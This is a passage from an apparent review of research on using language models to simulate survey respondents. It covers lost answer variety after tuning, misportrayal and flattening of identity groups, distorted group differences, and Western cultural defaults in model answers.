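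Any added variety would probably help a population that had almost none, but the shuffled answers also showed more realistic differences between parties. Across 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the simulated gap was in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%.

Shuffling the answer options is an odd way to create individuals. Two simulated people with the same traits disagree because one saw the options in a different order, an effect that pollsters normally treat as an error. Jang and colleagues do not know why the order changes the answers of a model that otherwise varies so little. They also did not test whether shuffling makes each simulated person's answers more coherent across questions.

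### What training does to variety

The failure gets worse when a developer turns a base model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three small open models with their base models on five target distributions, including a fair coin and the 70/30 split.

| Model family | Base model's distance from target | Instruction-tuned model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
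| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also unreliable, and all three failed on the two uneven distributions with five options. Still, tuning clearly increased the average distance in each family. In OLMo-2, whose developers published the model after every stage of training, the distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

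The base models saw a few worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones did not, which could have explained some of the gap. The researchers therefore gave both the same prompt and gradually applied the changes that tuning had made to Qwen2.5's parameters. The distance rose steadily, from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them. Extra training alone does not seem to be the cause, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on text without instructions did slightly better than the base model. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had already found that base models were better at generating random numbers and at games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

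**Likelihood training.** Anthis and colleagues also blame pretraining, because it teaches a model to produce likely text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this misunderstands the training objective. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose the next word is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. A model that gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives A 0.99 and B 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever B appears. With enough representative text, a model therefore minimises its penalty by matching the real proportions.

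Kang and colleagues tested seven base models against their tuned versions on conversations from five sources. The tuned models gave high probabilities to their own output and much lower ones to what people had written, while the base models gave the two about equal probabilities. However, base models sometimes wander off the subject.

The same objective can eliminate variety when data are scarce. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) proves that if each situation appears only once in the training data, with one person's answer, a model that fits the data perfectly will always give that answer in that situation. This can affect models fine-tuned on survey responses, because each detailed profile usually belongs to one respondent.

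**A preference for the typical.** Preference training may favour conventional answers because the raters do. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this with 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to find the response more helpful if a base model considered it more probable. If α is the strength of this bias and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the base model, then among equally good answers

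tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If β is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, an α of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7, which turns a 70/30 split into about 99.7/0.3. A modest bias could therefore be enough to nearly eliminate the minority answer, though the raters were judging helpful responses, not survey answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues instead that the penalty itself makes models overweight majority opinions.

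Preference training can't be the whole cause, however. Mistral's developers describe a tuning process without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet the tuned Mistral model was much worse than its base. OLMo-2 also got worse before preference training began.

A model may lose variety when the example responses used to tune it come from very few sources. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares several models built from the same Olmo 3 base, measuring how much 16 responses to each prompt differed in meaning across 15 tasks. A reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's variety in its first stage of tuning, which used worked solutions from two other models. An ordinary assistant, whose examples came from a wider range of sources, lost 38% at that stage and another 23 points in preference training. A set of models that went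 straight to reinforcement learning, without examples or preference training, kept 93% on average.

The comparison is imperfect because the assistant's training started from the reasoning model as it stood after its first training stage. Also, on tasks with right answers, some of the lost variety was mistakes. But the reasoning model lost even more variety, 78%, on prompts about contested values, where differing answers are not simply errors. Turning off its written reasoning did not restore the variety.

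Models from different companies may also share a style. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses exceeded 0.8 on a scale where unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, and two Alibaba models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. If models' opinions are also this similar, mixing several models will add less variety to a simulated population than one might hope.

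In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated responses make a poor comparison, since any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Even when two such answers expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But nobody collected human responses to the same requests, so it is unknown how much more varied people's answers would be. Jang and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because they compare the model with a stated target or a real survey. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, a tuned model's output can also be more varied than the human original, rather than less.

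**The task itself.** Some of the narrowing may come from the prediction task rather than from language models. A forecaster who knows little about a person does best by guessing close to the average, so many such guesses will vary less than the people they describe. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found too little variance in the predictions of both conventional statistical models and language models. It also tested language models after removing their safety training. The ratio of simulated to human variance rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss 120B but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3, so safety training does not always reduce variety.

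In Suchecki and Florès's results, the models seem to predict the typical answer for each profile. The researchers estimated the average answer of real people with each profile, then compared individual answers from models and people with that average. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, and 0.44 for real people. The models' answers followed the average more closely than real people's did, which is a fault in a sample meant to reproduce the diversity of those people.

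### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated their basic tests on five other tuned models, most of them newer than GPT-4o. The last column shows how often each model gave its most common answer when told to split its answers 70/30.

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | How often it chose that number | Most common answer in the 70/30 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 77% |
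| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 83% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, came much closer to real randomness than the others, though it still did badly on distributions with five options. All five newly tested models could write a list of 20 answers in almost exactly the right proportions.

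GPT-5.4's better results did not carry over to opinions. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used the model to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. They gave it 14 traits of each person and simulated each person 30 times at a temperature of 1. The averages on 27 questions about immigration and ethics were off by about 0.4 standard deviations. The spread was much worse. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average only 24% of the human one, and it was too small on every question. James Bisbee and colleagues had already reported too little variance in simulated survey answers in 2024, so the problem has persisted across several generations of models.

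On eight questions, all 60,360 simulated respondents gave the same answer. For example, they all said that claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is never justifiable, the lowest point on a ten-point scale, whereas real Singaporeans averaged 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.2. A few of the human answers may be careless, but hardly enough to explain a spread that wide. The simulated spread was closest to the human one on homosexuality, at about 70% of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model treats this as the one moral question on which Singaporeans are openly divided.

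The study mainly compared two ways of asking questions. Most researchers use what the study calls slow sampling, in which the model answers one question or a small block at a time and starts afresh after each. Fast sampling puts the whole questionnaire into a single prompt for each simulated person. It took 3 seconds per person instead of 20 and cost half as much. It might also have made the answers more coherent, since the model could see its earlier answers.

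Fast sampling reproduced the links between opinions somewhat better than slow sampling. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related and compared the pattern with that of the real respondents. For immigration, the two patterns correlated at 0.42 with fast sampling and 0.28 with slow sampling, while a fresh random draw from the real respondents reached 0.998. For ethics, the figures were 0.69 and 0.57. But fast sampling did not restore the missing variety. Its answers had 23% of the human standard deviation, and the two methods lost almost the same amount of variation on the same questions.

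## How demographic groups are distorted

If every simulated member of a group gave the same answer, the group's average could still be about right if that answer were typical of real members, but often it isn't. A label in the persona prompt, such as "blind person" or "Republican", can lead a model to portray the group in a way its members would not recognise, and models often fit such stereotypes more closely than real people do.

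### Text about a group and text by its members

Most online text does not state its author's race, gender or disability. Text that mentions "a blind person" is often about blind people and may well be written by someone sighted. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that an identity label therefore leads a model to describe a group as outsiders imagine it, which the paper calls misportrayal. For example, when GPT-4 gave its thoughts on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person has little reason to bring this up when discussing immigration, though a sighted person imagining blindness might well do so.

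The researchers tested the idea with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and non-members answered as they imagined its members would. In the summer of 2023, the researchers also told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, to speak from the perspective of each identity. For each identity, they collected 100 responses from members, 100 from non-members and 100 from each model.

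Everyone answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others were about political views. For each set of identities, the researchers chose the two topics on which the groups' opinions differed most in a large survey. In a third kind of task, participants judged whether a message was offensive or restated something in positive terms.

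Wang and colleagues removed the identity words from the answers and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then checked whether the human answer most similar to each model answer came from an insider or an outsider. They also used five other measures, such as word overlap, so that the result would not depend on one method. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 across the two political questions.

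On life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On politics, they were closer to outsiders' answers in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The other identities, including Black people, Asian people and men, showed no pattern as consistent. The offensiveness and restatement tasks showed no misportrayal, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

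Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal affects groups that outsiders mention more often than members do, which could explain why White people top the first list. White Americans rarely bring up their own race, so people of other races may write much of the text that mentions it. Non-binary and blind people are in the same position because outsiders often discuss them.

These counts show how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was, and they do not establish that the training text caused it. A further experiment came closer to establishing the cause by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", using two names for each of four groups. Names often appear beside text their owners wrote, so a name should lead a model to insiders' text more reliably than a label does. For Black men and women, names often moved the answers closer to those of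 insiders, except in Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White people. They cannot help with non-binary people or people with impaired vision, because no name signals either identity. These were the two groups that all four models misportrayed on both kinds of question.

### One version of each group

The same experiment tested for flattening and found that all four models gave less varied answers than members of the group did, on every question and by nearly every measure of diversity. For example, sets of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five answer categories. Participants categorized their own answers, while GPT-3.5 categorized the models' answers, which could explain part of the difference. But measures based on the text itself also showed less variety in the models' answers.

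For example, models writing as non-binary people often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real non-binary participants disagreed about the subject. One used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. A single typical answer leaves out such people, as well as smaller subgroups. For instance, Black and White women have different experiences, and a standard answer for "women" cannot express both.

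Raising the temperature did not restore this variety. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used more distinct words and phrases than the human participants, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers were still less varied than theirs on measures that reflect meaning.

Wang and colleagues expected both flattening and misportrayal to persist in newer models as long as developers train them to predict online text. Their argument about flattening depends on the disputed claim that likelihood training removes variety. Their argument about misportrayal doesn't, because a model that perfectly reproduced the proportions of its training text would still repeat outsiders' descriptions of a group if outsiders had written most of the text about it.

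Some researchers add identity labels only to get a wider range of ideas, for example to anticipate problems with a new product. The labels turned out to be unnecessary for this. Short invented life stories, with details like a cat named George, produced the most variety in three of the four models, and star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types did well in the fourth. Demographic labels also produced caricatures. When asked to comment on a friend's post, GPT-4 greeted the friend with "Hey girl!" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man.

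### How large the errors are now

The models in that experiment are now old, and researchers usually give newer ones more information than a single label. In 2026, Pew Research Center built digital twins of its survey panel members from their demographic profiles and earlier answers (Wang, Shan and Ku, *Necessary for What?*, 2026).

The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith et al., 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another chapter of the same study). Giving the model a person's earlier answers evidently did not prevent these errors.

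A simulation can be accurate overall and still have large errors within demographic groups. Verasight, a survey company that has experimented with synthetic panels, reports in its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that its first test, in 2025, came within four percentage points of the human result on common political questions, but the error within subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest. If a simulation overstates support among Democrats and understates it equally among Republicans, the two errors can cancel in the total. Some of the error in small subgroups comes from the human survey, because with only 50 respondents, chance alone can easily shift a percentage by 10 points.

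*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) makes a broader comparison, between three leading language models and ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The survey questions cover health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups differ by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

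A model can do worse than this baseline even if it correctly identifies which group is more favourable. Suppose 55% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates support a policy, and the groups are equally large. The survey average of 50% is five points off for each group. A model that estimates support at 70% among graduates and 30% among non-graduates has the direction right but is 15 points off for each. The baseline has the advantage of using human answers to the same question. But researchers usually add group labels to learn how groups differ, and here assuming no differences was more accurate than using the model's estimates of them.

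Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They also rarely identified which groups differed most. Models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model could make another less accurate.

### When differences grow and when they shrink

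Depending on the topic, Ratto found that models either exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups. These look like opposite faults, but one habit could produce both. Suppose a model gives every member of a group that group's most common answer, as models tend to do when they lack variety:

| Share who agree | Real group A | Real group B | Real gap | Simulated A | Simulated B | Simulated gap |
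|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities disagree | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Majorities agree | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The model turns a small gap between two groups into total opposition when their majorities disagree, and removes a larger gap when their majorities agree. The effect would normally be weaker than this because real personas contain more than one trait, but it would still explain why Pew's simulated public showed both exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers.

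This cannot be the only explanation, because groups also look too similar when researchers count the less likely answers. Wang, Shan and Ku calculated the probability of each answer option in eleven open models and averaged these probabilities over a group, so a 30% chance of disagreeing counted as 30% rather than zero. They used 63 questions on economic inequality from Pew's panel, with 1,000 respondents, and 27 on national identity and citizenship from another survey, with 1,513 respondents. They also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Pew questions. Each model received eight of a person's earlier answers and, in the main condition, the person's own demographic record.

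The comparison included only pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five points and by more than chance could explain, which gave 1,281 differences in the Pew data and 1,268 in the other survey. Even when given each respondent's own record, the models made groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin, and larger models made them too.

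This is hard to reconcile with Ratto's finding that the models erased differences between groups in access to services and other lived experience. Differences in the prompts may partly explain the conflict. Someone's income and earlier answers about money are good evidence of whether that person has savings, but a demographic label alone is weak evidence of whether someone could get a doctor's appointment. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

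Changing the persona can also have almost no effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's predictions with the answers of different demographic groups on Pew's panel. Replacing the entire demographic identity changed its predictions by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. If a prediction was off by 20 points, it moved by less than 0.4 points. Race had the weakest influence, and its effect depended most on how the researchers worded the prompt. A simulation of racial groups made this way would give nearly the same answers for each group.

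### Answers that follow the label

In other experiments, the persona matters far too much. On a scale where the total variance of real answers is 1, the European personas of Suchecki and Florès accounted for two to three times as much variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones:

| Source of answers | Variance the persona explains | Other variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
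| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

(The models' totals and their other variance are approximate because they follow from two published ratios.) Gemini's answers varied almost as much overall as real ones did, but mostly because it exaggerated differences between profiles. Simulated people with the same profile disagreed far too little. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that people's traits predict their simulated answers much better than their real ones. The simulated answers correlated only weakly with the real people's answers, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

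The researchers estimated that personal values, such as how important equality or wealth is to someone, accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in real people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's. The models relied most on whichever line of the persona was closest in meaning to the question. For a question about income differences, this might be the line about equal treatment, even if someone's country or experience matters more in reality.

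When Suchecki and Florès left the most influential trait out of the persona, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Leaving out the top three removed about half of the variation that the persona explained. The models seem to apply a simple rule to a few traits and to switch to others when one is missing. This also makes overall outlooks less varied. Answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions among real people but only about five in the simulations.

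The most striking distortions involve politics. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated answers. The result does not depend on how the researchers converted the answer options into numbers. Many conservatives hold egalitarian views about men and women, and some liberals hold traditional ones, but the simulations contained too few people of either kind.

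Newer models also exaggerate the differences between parties. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave GPT-6.1-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the real one, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among people. Opinions on unrelated subjects were also too strongly correlated. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, with the largest party gap and correlations across subjects 4.7 times as strong as the real ones, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

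Wang, Shan and Ku tested whether simulated group differences come from the label or from the individual. They paired each person's eight earlier answers with the demographic record of another, randomly chosen respondent, so a Catholic's answers might appear with an atheist's record. They then grouped the simulated answers by each person's real religion and, separately, by the religion in the prompt. If the groups differ mainly in the second grouping, the label is producing the differences.

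The control for this main pattern applied the same grouping to predictions the models made without seeing a demographic record. The result casts doubt on the common practice of validating silicon samples by checking whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass that check by attaching a standard opinion to each label, without having learned anything about how these particular people differ.

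The finding is compatible with groups looking too similar, because a label can produce most of the difference between two simulated groups even when that difference is smaller than the real one. Labels seem to exaggerate differences most often in politics, whereas Wang, Shan and Ku found the worst compression in religion and ethnic origin.

### Simulated people who like nearly everything

Errors in simulated political opinion could reflect the way people argue about politics online, so it is useful to also test a less contentious subject, such as music. *Tastes without distinction* simulated the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans who took part in a 2012 survey on the arts. Each persona included a person's age, race, sex, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in an urban area, and specified that the year was 2012. The model then indicated whether this person liked each of 17 genres,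 from opera and bluegrass to rap and reggae.

The study collected 554,940 sets of answers from three early 2025 models, with 30 sets per person from GPT-4.1 and 15 each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. It compared each simulated person with the real one using the Jaccard distance, which is the number of genres only one of them likes divided by the number at least one of them likes. If the real person likes jazz and blues and the simulated one likes jazz, blues, country and pop, they share two of the four genres, so the distance is 0.5.

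The simulated respondents liked too many kinds of music. The study calls them "super-omnivorous", after the sociological term "cultural omnivore" for someone with broad tastes. The models may have a general tendency to say yes, since every question asked whether the person liked something. They could also be treating dislike of a kind of music as impolite. Either way, the error would lead a market researcher to overestimate the audience for almost any genre.

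The study modelled the distance between each real person's tastes and the simulated ones, and found that the WEIRD account did not explain the errors well. On that account, models should simulate the tastes of educated, well-off Westerners most accurately. But a bias towards liking things affects how models simulate people whether or not they resemble the typical author of the training text, so adding text by underrepresented groups would not necessarily remove it.

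The simulations also badly distorted the associations between musical tastes, which the researchers measured for all 136 pairs of genres. Among real people, someone who likes blues may be more likely to enjoy classic rock, for example, and such connections help give a taste its social meaning.

The simulations were little better at reproducing links between taste and social position. They skewed the link between age and taste towards youth, revived outdated links between class and taste, and caricatured the links between taste and both gender and race. A sociologist who used these answers to study class and music might therefore rediscover an old theory about taste rather than learn how Americans lived in 2012. The problem is related to misportrayal, since people have written a great deal about what rich and poor, or Black and White, listeners are supposed to like.

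### Political lean

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to build OpinionQA, a test that compares a model's answers with those of different groups of Americans. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) recounts that the answers systematically overrepresented some groups and underrepresented others. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė summarise early research on GPT-3.5 as showing that its answers mainly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans, with "moderate Democrat" as the closest match.

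These results concern a model's default answers, without a persona. Argyle and colleagues had hoped that a model could imitate a conservative well when asked, even if it leans left by default. OpinionQA tested this kind of prompting by adding a description of the group, which brought only modest improvement. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) notes that differences in accuracy between groups remained. Adults aged 65 or older were among the groups that the default answers represented least well, but the experiment with group descriptions left out age. Later studies cited in *Speak vs. Know* also found that personas can narrow these gaps but not close them.

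Current evidence suggests that language models still represent Republicans less accurately than Democrats. Republicans were one of the groups for which Pew Research Center's digital twins were especially error-prone. Pew also says that studies of AI estimates, including some of its own, found Republican views harder to represent than Democratic ones.

A larger error for Republicans does not necessarily mean that a model leans left, because the error can go in either direction. Suppose 70% of Republicans oppose a policy. A simulation in which 40% oppose it makes them too liberal, and one in which all of them oppose it makes them too conservative, but both are off by 30 points. A model that exaggerates party differences would be expected to make the second error. GPT-3 also showed no consistent lean in the 2022 experiments. It underestimated Trump's share of the vote in 2016 and overestimated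 it in 2020.

A model's default political lean should distort its answers most when the persona gives little guidance. If a prompt mentions age and region but not party, the model has to fill in a political outlook and may use its own default. Stating the party reduces this problem but may lead the model to caricature that party's supporters. To tell the two errors apart, researchers have to report whether each party's simulated answers are too far left or too far right, as well as the size of the error.

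### Where personas do track real groups

Stating a persona's party works very well for predicting votes, as GPT-3's results for strong partisans already showed. A later case study of the 2024 US election by Sen and colleagues, cited by Suchecki and Florès, tested which design choices affected a simulation's accuracy. Adding attitudes such as party identification and ideology to the persona had the strongest and most consistent effect.

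Votes are a favourable case because party determines most of them. If 95% of strong Republicans vote for their candidate and every simulated one does, the error is only five points. If 60% of them share an opinion on some other question and every simulated one holds it, the error is 40 points, even though the model has followed the label in exactly the same way. Success at predicting elections is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict confidence in banks.

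Personas also work for some questions that are not about voting. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* recorded its predictions before the human answers came in, so it could not choose an analysis afterwards to make them look accurate. For three of the four ways of grouping respondents, the simulation correctly predicted which of 21 questions would separate the groups and which group would score higher. This is useful for choosing survey questions that reveal differences between groups.

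Ideology was the exception. In an earlier pilot, the model correctly predicted the direction of the difference between ideological groups on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. So although ideology helps greatly in predicting votes, it can mislead a model on other subjects, perhaps because the model applies familiar differences between liberals and conservatives to topics that have little to do with politics.

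Despite their criticism, Suchecki and Florès think synthetic respondents can help compare broad segments of a population and explore which way opinions are likely to lean. They cite a study by Chen and colleagues that compared models with 67,201 people in 74 countries. The models reproduced most of the ways that economic preferences vary with demographic traits, but their match with individuals was modest. Suchecki and Florès advise against using synthetic respondents to study differences within a segment.

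Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that language models can sometimes do better than people, including members of the group in question, at estimating a group's average judgement on a subjective question, such as how offensive a message is. Members may know their own views perfectly and still estimate the average poorly, because each has personal opinions that others in the group don't share.

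The argument depends on how errors add up:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose members of a group rate a message on a five-point scale, and their ratings are right on average with a standard deviation of 1. Using one member's rating as an estimate then gives an average squared error of 1. A model that is always half a point too high has no variance, so its squared error is 0.25, all from bias. The model's lack of variety is an advantage here. *From Fallback to Frontline* lists low variance among the main reasons models can do better, and does not attribute this to lived experience.

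With enough people, their average rating is more accurate than the model's. Averaging the ratings of ten independent group members reduces the variance to 0.1, while asking the model ten times does not reduce its half-point bias.

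## Whose culture the agents express

A model that stands in for people in Jordan or Kenya may still express its default values, the ones it expresses when the prompt names no country. Naming the country may instead replace those defaults with a picture of the country that its residents would not recognise.

### Answers without a country

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which catalogues such audits, identifies the model as GPT-3.5. Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each question from the model and correlated its average answers with each nation's. They then compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations.

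The model's answers resembled people's less the further their culture was from that of the United States (a correlation of −0.70). Its answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, New Zealand and Great Britain. They were least similar to those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Similarity to the model correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both national income per person and the UN's Human Development Index, so the model may resemble people in rich countries generally rather than Americans specifically. It was also unlike every nation on two of the main dimensions along which the answers varied, so even the nations most similar to it were not necessarily very similar.

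The model showed the same bias in a categorization task. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in Western countries tend to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because they are used together. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When Atari and colleagues asked how an average person might complete "I am…", the model mostly listed personal characteristics, as Westerners do, rather than family ties or social roles.

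*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) summarises two other early audits. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues combined 2,203 questions from Pew with 353 from the World Values Survey and found that a model's default answers were closer to some countries' than to others'. Naming a country changed the answers but did not make them match that country's. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with data from 107 countries and territories. Without a named country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies.

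Tao and colleagues used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places each society on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), cultural prompting, or telling a model which country to answer for, brought later GPT versions closer to the country's real position for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the version.

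### What newer models choose

A newer open model has a similar default. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, asked a model the map's questions without a persona, and its answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. They also had gpt-oss-20B invent a person, with a plausible country, for each of 93,312 combinations of values. The combinations covered every level of religious faith, trust and national pride equally often, but most of the invented people lived in North America or Europe, and the United States was the most common country.

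Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, tested 20 models from American, Chinese, European and Russian developers on 224 short scenarios. Each scenario offered two defensible choices, one of them more secular or more "emancipative", which means favouring autonomy and equality over obedience. Averaged over four roles, the models made the secular or emancipative choice about two-thirds of the time. That figure may be too high, because each scenario's options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or emancipative one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more liberal than it is. The study also had no human respondents, so the results cannot show which country's values the models are closest to.

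The test does show how much a model's apparent values depend on the situation. The models made the secular or emancipative choice 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting for a user. They made it in 76% of cases about family and 55% of those about science. Some models were much more consistent across roles than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied by at most 11 points on each scale, while those of A-vibe, a Russian model, varied by 50 points on the secular scale, so a single score is a poor summary of its values.

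Values may also show in a model's advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The paper reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap, 1.85 points, for Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where Jeripity Venkata found the advice 0.43 points less individualist and attributed this to an outdated stereotype.

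These gaps are unreliable because the audit seems to compare the advice with the wrong survey questions. It uses question 75 of the World Values Survey to measure views on gender roles and question 71 to measure respect for authority. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the questions on trust in institutions. The audit's questions on divorce and obedience have the same problem, and the Japanese result also depends on these comparisons.

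The ratings of the advice do not depend on the survey. On a scale where 3 is balanced and higher scores favour the individual, the models' advice in English averaged 4.23 when no country was named. When users writing in English said which country they came from, the average across nine other countries was 3.71, ranging from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. The models adjusted their advice, but it still leaned towards the individual in every country, though only barely in India. The raters are also language models, so they may have the same lean.

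### Where the default comes from

Atari and colleagues attribute the Western default mainly to training text. People in poorer countries are less likely to use the internet, and AI companies less often collect what these people write. English also dominates the text and tools that developers use. Further training may add to this bias, because developers decide which outputs are harmful, and societies disagree about that. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the people who rate answers during preference training come mostly from English-speaking, individualist societies and may rate advice as more helpful when it favours personal autonomy.

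Some evidence supports the explanation that the models' cultural leanings come from their training text. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models' answers with the World Values Survey. BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages, gave the least Western answers. But random answers do not favour any country, so a model that answers more erratically will also look less Western. This is a serious alternative explanation because BLOOM is older and weaker than GPT-4.

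Models made for a particular region have not solved the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais on Arabic-speaking countries, Airavata on India and YandexGPT-5-Lite on Russia. All three predicted local people's answers less accurately than both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the Arab countries, Jais was less accurate when asked to predict local answers than when it answered by default. These models are small, so their weakness may reflect their size more than their training text. Chuyao Wang cites an experiment by Naous and colleagues in which models, including ones built for Arabic, favoured Western names, foods and other cultural items over Arab ones even when working in Arabic.

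### How the question changes the answer

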